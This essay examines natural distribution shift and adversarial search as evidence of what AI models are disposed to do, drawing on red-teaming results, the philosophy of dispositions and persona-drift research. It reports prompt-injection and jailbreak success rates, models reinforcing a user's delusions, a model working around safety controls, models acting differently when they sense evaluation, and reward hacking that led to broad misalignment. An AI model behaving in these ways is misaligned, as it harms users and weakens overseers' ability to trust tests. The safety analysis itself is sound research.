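# Natural distribution shift and adversarial search as evidence of what AI models are disposed to do

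## Two ways a safety failure comes to light

Natural distribution shift and adversarial search are two sources of evidence about how an AI model behaves outside the situations its developers prepared it for. In natural shift, the model misbehaves when ordinary use puts it in an unfamiliar situation, such as a very long conversation or a rare language. In adversarial search, someone searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, and finds one. Reports of the two kinds of failure can look much the same, because both show an input and the harmful output that followed, but the failures support different conclusions about the model.

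A case from 2025 shows a failure that emerged in ordinary use. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025, he asked it a question about pi, according to Michigan Public (2026). The conversation turned to mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him he was creating a new framework. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, and that by the end Brooks believed he had found a formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, let go of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

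Nobody in that story was trying to make the model fail. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI has since worked on this, and in May 2026 it reported that safe responses on its default model had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

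The contrasting case involves a coding agent, a model that reads files and runs tools on a user's behalf. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated attacker called Shade that plants text in the material such an agent reads, giving it instructions that did not come from the user (a prompt injection). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the attacker trained on 40 scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each of the same 40. Against an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, with nothing else changed, the new attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios.

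### How developers train and test an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets the model play many different characters. Developers then train it to play one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This second stage, called post-training, may include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. A model's persona is the character it is playing at a given moment.

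A model generates each response from a context, which is everything it has received so far, including standing instructions, the conversation, documents and tool results. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, randomly draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same context can produce a safe response on one run and an unsafe response on the next. Lu and colleagues observed this in Qwen 3 32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They began a conversation with a jailbreak, an input written or optimized to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. They then asked a series of harmless questions, followed by a request for help getting a fake passport. The model refused that request in half of the runs.

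Post-training can cover only a tiny part of the contexts a model might encounter. For the rest, the developer relies on good behaviour generalizing, and mostly it does. Accidental failures and attacks can both occur in contexts that training didn't cover. For example, OpenAI's safeguards are less reliable in very long conversations, which are uncommon. Attackers sometimes encode a request. One reason, according to Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Leaderboard*, is that the model may have had less safety training against requests in that form.

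A tester can look for safety failures by sampling contexts or by searching for bad ones. Most testing before release leans toward search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the usual test suite at AI companies as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. In their own method, developed at OpenAI, they sample real ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, cut each one off after a user's message, have the unreleased model write the next response, and grade the result. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way across four releases. Anthropic also does some of both. It audits its models in scenarios built for the purpose, and it monitors its own staff's use of them. Through that monitoring, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls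 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

### Natural shift and adversarial search

Natural shift is a difference between the contexts a model was trained on and those it meets in use, provided nobody created the difference to make the model fail. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measure a narrower version, the difference between users' prompts after a model's release and the prompts used to fine-tune it. They took English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI's models, and scored the overlap between groups of them. Scores near 0 mean a large shift. Groups from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while groups from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05.

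The shift is real, and it led to worse results. Small models fine-tuned on one population of prompts and tested on another lost, on average, 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models fine-tuned on the test population. Another AI model chose the preferred answer in each comparison, so the figure measures its preferences and does not show a fall in safety.

Adversarial search means choosing or optimizing contexts because they make the model fail. It can take little effort, as when a tester reuses logged conversations that went badly, or much more. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organization, assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, which can be combined into more than 100 million variants. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous domains, such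 as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert-guided ones included 385 and 231, respectively.

In the same tests, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But they tested only fixed attacks, leaving out the most powerful kind of search, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the live target and adapts the attack to its responses. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

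### Two questions inside one contrast

Calling a failure "natural" or "adversarial" conflates two questions. The first is whether the context would have arisen without anyone seeking a failure. The second is whether the tester sampled the context or searched for it. Either answer to the first can occur with either answer to the second, which gives four combinations.

| | The tester sampled the context | The tester searched for the context |
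|---|---|---|
| **Innocent context** | Williams and colleagues audit randomly drawn ChatGPT conversations and pick up GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. | Lu and colleagues have a simulated user in emotional distress confide in a model, to see whether its replies turn harmful. |
| **Hostile context** | Williams and colleagues count disallowed outputs, such as sexual content, in real traffic that includes users who were trying to get them. | Gray Swan's attacker makes 200 attempts to hijack a coding agent in each scenario. |

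Failures are easiest to misclassify when they come from innocent inputs that researchers searched for. In one of the conversations staged by Lu and colleagues, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. The messages involved no trick, and a person in distress could plausibly send similar ones. But the researchers chose the user's behaviour because it might lead to trouble, so the conversation is not evidence of how often real ones end that way. The same caution applies to the widely reported tests in which a model blackmails a fictional executive, which CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls "stress tests, not ordinary interactions".

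Hostile contexts sampled from real traffic are the hardest to find good data on. Williams and colleagues graded the model's outputs and did not sort users by intention, so their rates for disallowed content mix people who pushed for it with people who got it by accident. Intention is also not always clear-cut. Lu and colleagues describe a third pattern, between the single deliberate jailbreak and the conversation that goes wrong by itself, in which the user slowly escalates over a long exchange.

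How a context reached the tester can matter as much as where it came from. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations consist of real prompts from real users, many of whom may have meant no harm. But the prompts count as searched for, because OpenAI picked them for having made earlier models misbehave. Similarly, Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was innocent, but it reached the newspapers because it went so badly, not because someone drew it at random from ChatGPT's traffic.

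### Existence claims and frequency claims

An existence claim is the claim that at least one context produces the failure. One confirmed example proves it, and no number of unsuccessful searches can refute it. A frequency claim is the claim that the failure occurs at a certain rate under a reference distribution, which is a stated population of contexts with their probabilities. The Brooks case establishes an existence claim about ChatGPT as it was in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the failure occurred.

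The results for Claude Sonnet 5 contain both. "7 of 40 scenarios" is a tally of existence claims, counting the scenarios in which some planted text worked. "0.3% of attempts" is a frequency, but only over the attempts the attacker happened to make, so a better attacker could raise it to 19.47% without any change to the model. Neither number is the chance that a programmer using Sonnet 5 tomorrow will have the agent hijacked. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as reflecting a highly permissive threat model, useful as a stress test, rather than the threats it expects in the world.

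Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated search shows where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is, while direct sampling shows how often failures happen but misses rare ones. Williams and colleagues give an example of a failure that sampling could miss, a catastrophic one that happens once in 10 million conversations. The probability that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten a day.

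A failure rate also means little unless the population it was measured on is specified. Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will produce extremely long or repetitive output, using prompts they generate by having a second language model turn random numbers into words. Their estimates vary substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against treating the estimates as deployment rates. The estimates are still useful for comparing models, since every model can be tested on the same artificial population of prompts.

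The distinction between the two kinds of failure predates chatbots. In the 2010s, researchers working on image classifiers found that they could compute changes to a picture that were too small for a person to see but made a classifier mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. Other researchers studied what happened when nobody tampered with the photographs, but they came from a different source than the training set or were blurred or badly lit. The two lines of work had their own test sets and remedies, and researchers also studied whether progress on one carried over to the other. Seegmiller and Preum place their work on users' prompts in the second line, usually called out-of-distribution robustness.

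With language models, the stakes are higher and the questions are less clear-cut. It is unclear what it means to call a model disposed to do something harmful if the conditions for it may never arise. When an optimizer finds a context that no ordinary user would write, the result may reveal something about the model or mostly something about the optimizer. It also matters in practice whether a model that resists attack can be trusted in a long, sincere conversation, and whether ordinary good behaviour is evidence of resistance to attack. When someone finds a failure by searching for it, the developer needs to estimate how often it would happen in everyday use, then decide how much weight to give that estimate relative to the fact that the failure exists. That decision may depend on whether the developer is worried about an unlucky user or a determined attacker.

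## What it means for a model to be disposed to do something

A disposition is what a thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A wine glass that spends fifty years in a cupboard is still fragile. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define dispositions precisely. Their disagreement matters for testing AI models because a tester observes a model in some contexts and infers what it would do in others.

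The most obvious definition is the simple conditional analysis, on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). For the glass, C is a blow and M is breaking. For a language model, C might be a request for help with a cyberattack, and M would be providing that help.

The definition assumes that the object would do one particular thing. A language model's response to the same context can vary from run to run, so the closest equivalent is an elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed context produces the failure. In Lu and colleagues' fake passport conversation, for example, this probability was about one half.

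### Finks, masks and mimics

The simple analysis also fails for objects that involve no chance at all. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass alone, but resolves to cast a spell that toughens it the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, so according to the simple analysis it isn't fragile. But it is a perfect duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, and those are fragile. Philosophers call this kind of interference, in which the stimulus itself triggers the loss of the disposition, a fink. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker does the same to a live wire. A fink can also work in reverse, giving an object a disposition just in time to manifest it.

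The spell toughens the glass itself, whereas a request to a chatbot doesn't normally change the network's weights. But the service that runs the chatbot can switch networks. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, mention systems that route a single conversation between a standard model and a reasoning model. Suppose a service routed every dangerous-looking request to a more cautious model. Until such a request arrived, the service would be running a model that would comply with it, but the request would cause the service to replace that model before it could answer.

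A mask leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect. Packing material masks a glass's fragility, and an antidote masks a poison's toxicity. Similarly, if a separate program reads a model's output and blocks dangerous text, the model is still disposed to write the text, but the user never receives it. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 ran without extra safeguards, so they tested the model without such a mask.

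Mimics are the opposite case, in which an object behaves as if it had a disposition it lacks. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of an iron pot with a grenade attached, which breaks when struck but isn't fragile. A possible counterpart comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that the model's post-training encouraged this goal, and think the network generated a secret that an AI character might plausibly have.

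Whether mimicry matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Lewis observes that HIV disables the body's defences and other pathogens then kill the patient, yet everyone calls HIV a lethal virus. Lethality depends only on the result, whereas fragility depends on how the object comes to break. Having a secret goal is like fragility in this respect, so the paperclip transcript is weak evidence of one. Leaking a customer's data because a web page contained an instruction to do so is more like lethality, because the customer has lost the data whatever happened inside the model.

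Lewis repairs the simple analysis by requiring a causal basis, an intrinsic property of the object that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the object kept the property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass has such a property in its molecular structure, so it counts as fragile. In a language model, the natural place to look for a causal basis is the weights. The repair doesn't deal with masks, but Lewis suspects that how we describe them is largely a matter of "book-keeping". We can say either that a poison is disposed to kill when swallowed and that antidotes mask this disposition, or that it is disposed to kill when swallowed without an antidote.

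### Why one bad context settles little

Even carefully worded conditional analyses face difficulties, and *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) lists five further problems for them. The first is the Achilles' heel, which Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, explains with Manley and Wasserman's example of a concrete block. The block withstands heavy forces, but if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. Nobody would call the block fragile, even though it would break if someone dropped it that way. Conversely, a crystal glass that would survive one particular kind of fall is still fragile.

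Manley and Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with a proportion. An object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which C holds. Unlike a single conditional, this account also explains how dispositions can come in degrees. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of those situations.

On this account, a jailbreak that someone finds by searching may be an Achilles' heel. If one exact string of text makes a model help with a cyberattack, the model really is disposed to help when it receives that string, and an attacker can exploit this. But it doesn't follow that the model is disposed to help with cyberattacks in general, just as the block's weak corner doesn't make it fragile.

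Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they break when she drops them. Some rods that break in her laboratory, at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, wouldn't break in her kitchen, so she would classify them differently there. She would be right both times, because "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a single property until someone specifies the circumstances. Almost anything breaks if it is cold enough or hit hard enough, so a test that allows any temperature or force can't separate fragile things from sturdy ones. Similarly, if a tester can search contexts without limit, nearly every model may fail in at least one.

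The proportion account has its own difficulty, which is explaining what makes a proportion suitable. In Vetter's examples, the proportion varies widely. A typical fragile object might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. A man might count as disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on a third of evenings. If the cases include every situation a glass could be in, and it is safe in a cupboard in most of them, even a fragile glass might break in less than 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some cases may deserve more weight than others, for instance because they are closer to what actually happens, and that nobody has a clear way to compare infinite sets of cases.

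AI testers can get around part of this problem by sampling from a reference distribution. But they still have to choose the distribution, and their choice can matter more than anything they learn about the model. Suppose a model gives harmful replies in 30% of long conversations with distressed users and in 0.01% of all other conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is of the first kind, the overall rate is 0.0001 × 30% + 0.9999 × 0.01%, or about 0.013%. In a test suite where half the conversations are of the first kind, the same model has a rate of about 15%, more than a thousand times as high. A company with a general-purpose chatbot has reason to care about the 0.013% rate, while a crisis helpline should care about the 30% rate.

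Vetter also considers chance. She imagines an object that has a 99% probability of breaking each time someone drops it. There may be no kind of fall in which it would definitely break, yet it is surely fragile. She therefore counts each possible outcome as a separate case, so that a single proportion covers both the variety of situations and the chance within each one. For a language model, this amounts to averaging the elicitation probability over the reference distribution.

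The average failure rate is the right number for predicting how many ordinary users will see a failure, but models with the same average can differ in how easily an attacker can make them fail. Suppose two models each have an average failure rate of 1%. One always fails in 1% of contexts and never in the rest, while the other fails 1% of the time in every context. An attacker who finds one of the first model's bad contexts can make it fail every time. Searching for a better context doesn't help against the second model, but an attacker can still succeed through repetition, since 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

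### Does safety training mask a disposition or remove it?

Before safety training, a network can write a character who explains how to commit a crime. Afterwards, it plays an assistant that refuses to explain. One could say that the training removed a harmful disposition, or that it masks one that is still there.

Handfield and Bird give an argument that supports the first description. Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself will shed its brittle structure when something strikes it. They think this glass isn't fragile, because the safeguard is now part of it. They also compare two milk drinkers. Jim's body makes lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. Joon's body doesn't, so he adds some to his drink. Joon is lactose intolerant and takes an antidote, but nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant with a built-in antidote. Safety training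 changes a network's weights, so it is more like Jim's enzyme than Joon's. On this view, a network that reliably refuses is not disposed to comply.

Other philosophers think that an object can contain its own masks and finks. Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones. Kittle reports two examples from Randolph Clarke. In one, a strong man acquires an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. In the other, Clarke recalls breaking free of the defenders in a childhood football game, then dropping the ball before he reached the goal. He was able to score but also liable to fumble. Sungho Choi replies that this reasoning absurdly implies that aluminium is disposed to rust, with its protective oxide layer as the mask, and that healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky.

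Kittle offers a way to decide between such cases. It is absurd to say that an object has two opposite dispositions if both concern the same circumstances and both require the response nearly every time. But a bird can be disposed to fly in ordinary air and to fall in a vacuum, and a boy can be disposed both to score and to fumble if he scores on 30% of his runs and fumbles on 20%. By the same reasoning, a model can't be disposed both to refuse the same requests nearly always in ordinary chat and to comply with them nearly always there, but it can be disposed to refuse in ordinary chat and to comply in contexts that its training didn't cover.

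The remaining empirical question is what happens when something disables the safeguard. If the safeguard only masks the harmful disposition, harmful behaviour should return without anyone teaching it, whereas if training removed the disposition, someone would have to train it in again. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training. This favours the mask explanation, since benign data doesn't teach harm. Kaplan also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. "Mask" may be the wrong word here, because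 the training seems to have changed the model's disposition in chat but not in agentic work. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that safety training produces only "shallow" dispositions.

Kaplan's own experiment gives a clearer example of masking inside a model. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked the model questions such as whether it would accept being shut down or take resources it didn't need. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Yet measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

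The reasoning step masked a change that had already taken place. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was not writing down bad intentions and then giving a polite answer. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did. The experiment shows that one part of a model's processing can mask inclinations stored in its weights. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training works this way, because here the harmful training came last and the mask was a setting that an operator can turn off.

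### The network or the character

Whether a safeguard is internal depends on what we count as the object. Handfield and Bird illustrate this with a pile of uranium large enough to melt down and a fail-safe mechanism that drops boron rods into it if radiation rises. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and mechanism isn't. Similarly, a network can have a disposition that the finished product, with its filters and monitoring, lacks.

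The network in a language model also plays a character, and the two may have different dispositions. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. A novelist who writes a convincing murderer need not be disposed to murder anyone. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that the character plausibly has a mind, because psychological descriptions of it allow accurate predictions. On this view, the network is only the engine that simulates the character.

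Beckmann and Butlin discuss several other candidates for the bearer of a mind, including the hardware, the network as it runs in one conversation, and personas tied either to one conversation or to the model as a whole. They also report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the network itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make predictions from the network's dispositions, because it is true but not very helpful to say that the network will produce nearly any kind of text in some context.

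The choice of bearer affects what a jailbreak shows. Suppose a jailbreak works by getting the network to play a villain. If the assistant is the bearer, the jailbreak acts as a fink by removing the character that would have refused, so the villain's answer reveals little about the assistant. If the network is the bearer, the answer manifests one of its dispositions. The network or the whole product is the better choice for preventing harm, because the dangerous text reaches the user whichever character produced it. The character is often more useful for predicting behaviour in an ordinary context that nobody has tested, as long as the network keeps playing it, but Lu and colleagues measured models drifting away from the assistant persona during some kinds of conversation.

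It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. Marks and colleagues, who are unsure themselves, describe two opposing views. In the first, the network is a neutral simulator that predicts what the assistant would probably do. In the second, the network has some agency of its own and plays the assistant only as a means to its own ends. If so, the assistant's good character would be poor evidence of how the network will behave when more is at stake.

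### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Researchers can study dispositions without first deciding what entity has them. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat traits such as truthfulness, sycophancy and harmfulness as qualities that may appear as consistent patterns of behaviour. They infer even beliefs and intentions from behaviour, and find that how consistently a model shows these traits varies with its size, fine-tuning and prompt.

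Ward and colleagues' most useful distinction is between stationary and reflective traits. They score a trait in successive periods of a conversation. A trait is stationary if earlier behaviour doesn't affect the distribution of later scores, which implies that the expected score stays the same. A trait is reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in the same conversation. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness could each be stationary or reflective, depending on the context.

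This matters for the proportion account because each reply a model gives becomes part of the context for the next. If harmfulness is stationary, a tester can estimate it from short conversations and apply the result to long ones. But if it is reflective, one harmful reply makes another more likely, and single-question tests will miss the effect.

Different dispositions can produce the same behaviour in the contexts someone has observed, so a purely behavioural approach may not distinguish them. Marks and colleagues discuss models that learned to write insecure code and then, on unrelated questions, expressed a desire to harm humans. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Both models had learned to produce essentially the same code, so one could not tell from the code alone which of them had become broadly misaligned.

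Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, concludes from such possibilities that approved outputs can't establish that a model is aligned. Evidence of alignment would have to show that the model's dispositions remain stable under perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives. Zare also argues that real character requires a form of bodily regulation, continuity over time and an integrated sense of self. That may be right about character in Aristotle's sense, but dispositions require less, since a glass can be fragile without having a sense of self.

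A behaviourist could answer that a trait covers everything the model would do, including in unobserved contexts, so the fault lies with the evidence and not the definition. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a tester whose evidence differs systematically from ordinary use. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. The model then began adding the annotations when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated. For a model like this, the test is a fink because it removes the behaviour that users would see. More tests of the same kind would repeat the error.

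Measuring a model's internal activity can sometimes help. In Kaplan's experiment, these measurements indicated a shift that appeared in the model's answers only once reasoning was turned off. But outside evaluators of closed models don't have access to this activity.

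## Failures in unusual but innocent contexts

Researchers have studied safety failures under natural shift mostly in long conversations and in languages with little text online. They usually attribute these failures to safety training that barely covers these cases, earlier instructions losing influence as a conversation grows, or the model drifting away from the assistant persona.

The simplest explanation is that a model learns many languages during its initial training on text, but developers have done most of their safety training in English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can therefore answer questions in languages that its safety training barely covered. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) add that developers have too little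 data on which answers native speakers prefer.

Weaker safety in low-resource languages doesn't always come from a failure to recognize harmful requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models' internal activity can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in these languages, yet the models still fail to refuse the harmful ones. Strengthening the link between this internal signal and refusal improved safety without changing the weights.

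Instructions can also lose influence as a conversation grows. Developers often place them at the start of the context, so they make up a shrinking share of it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who found that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspect that the network gives the opening instructions less weight as other text accumulates. But this can't explain every failure in a long conversation, because models also drift when they have no opening instructions.

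### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant persona inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had the models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five versions of its instructions, which made 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these over the remaining answers to give each role a position in the space of possible activations.

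They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were near one end, while consultants and reviewers were near the other. The models' default assistant was close to the consultants' end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other directions.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. This lets them measure the model's position along the axis during any response.

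To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they pushed the activations along it while the models were running. When they pushed away from the assistant, the models took on other identities more readily, and Qwen made up a birthplace and years of work experience. Pushing toward the assistant in models that hadn't yet been through post-training made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to get much of its character from helpful people in the training text.

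### Which conversations cause drift

For the main experiment, Lu and colleagues used four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, making 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another AI model played the user and made no attempt to jailbreak the model under test, which had no special instructions.

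The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The pattern was the same in all three models, regardless of which of three AI models played the user.

The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model in its usual persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Conversation length still matters indirectly, because a user's messages depend on the conversation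 so far.

A model that leaves the assistant persona seems to lose a protection against giving harmful answers, but whether it then gives them depends on the character it adopts. To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations by assigning the model a role and asking it an unrelated question, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. The further the opening had moved the model from the assistant persona, the more often it gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models that stayed close to the persona very rarely gave any. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

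This experiment used explicit role instructions, so it doesn't show how often natural drift leads to harm. The evidence that natural drift can cause harm comes from a few staged conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." This resembles what happened to Allan Brooks, but here the researchers could see that the model had moved far from the assistant persona.

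Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in place with a method they call activation capping. At each of several layers, they adjust the activation *h* using the axis *v* and a threshold *τ*:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If that position is below the threshold, the formula raises it to the threshold, and otherwise nothing changes. They set the threshold at roughly the assistant's typical position.

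Lu and colleagues tested capping against persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these jailbreaks drew harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four capability tests. When they replayed the staged conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion.

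The same intervention helped against both deliberate attacks and innocent drift, so both probably cause failures partly by moving the model away from its assistant persona. But about 40% of the harmful responses to jailbreaks remained, so a shift in persona can't be the whole explanation. The study is also a limited guide to current products, because none of its models was at the frontier, all of them answered without a reasoning step, and the users were simulated.

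Longer coding sessions complicate the finding that coding keeps models in their usual persona. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly coding, from 29 people. They copied each session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and scored how assistant-like the answer was. They compared this with the answer to the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. The model might say it has no preferences after the filler but choose Python after a coding session.

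Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one very long session. Real coding lowered the scores of 17 models by at least 0.30 points on a three-point scale, compared with filler. The shift appeared early and didn't grow steadily, so the session's content seems to matter more than its length. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted.

These results concern the model's manner, and choosing Python is harmless. The size of the effect also depends on which AI model scores it. Across the full set of sessions, the AI judges disagreed even about its average direction, although simpler measures, such as counts of hedging phrases, also showed a change. The study gives developers a reason to test safety late in real coding sessions, but it doesn't show that the models became unsafe there.

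### Attractor states

Conversations between AI models can also take an unusual course without any attack. In 2025, Anthropic reported that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 had an attractor, a state or pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbolic exchanges. This may have happened because each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, and the effect compounded.

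Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in ordinary debates. They had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each response into numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies began in much the same place, then moved toward a region characteristic of the model. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own style, which included commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

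One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence than it appears. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's own responses, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate. But this squared distance equals the sum of the two groups' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio exceeds 1 even when the groups overlap completely. Two other results are more persuasive. The models still separated without the debating roles, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

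Attractors make the end of a conversation partly predictable, but a tester who examines only the opening turns won't find them. Attractors aren't necessarily harmful, and Ko and Geiping measured style and opinions, not safety. The assistant persona may be an attractor too, since Lu and colleagues found that a few practical questions could bring a jailbroken Qwen back to that persona.

### Rare languages

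In 2023, Deng and colleagues directly compared failures that users trigger innocently with failures they trigger deliberately. They collected 315 harmful English questions, had native speakers translate them into nine languages, and put the questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They asked each question alone in the "unintentional" condition and added a popular English jailbreak from the internet in the "intentional" condition. GPT-4 then judged whether the answers, translated back into English, were unsafe.

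| Unsafe answers | English | Thai | Bengali | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, question alone** | 0.63% | 18.10% | 28.25% | 8.57% |
| **ChatGPT, with jailbreak** | 72.06% | 81.90% | 83.17% | 71.43% |
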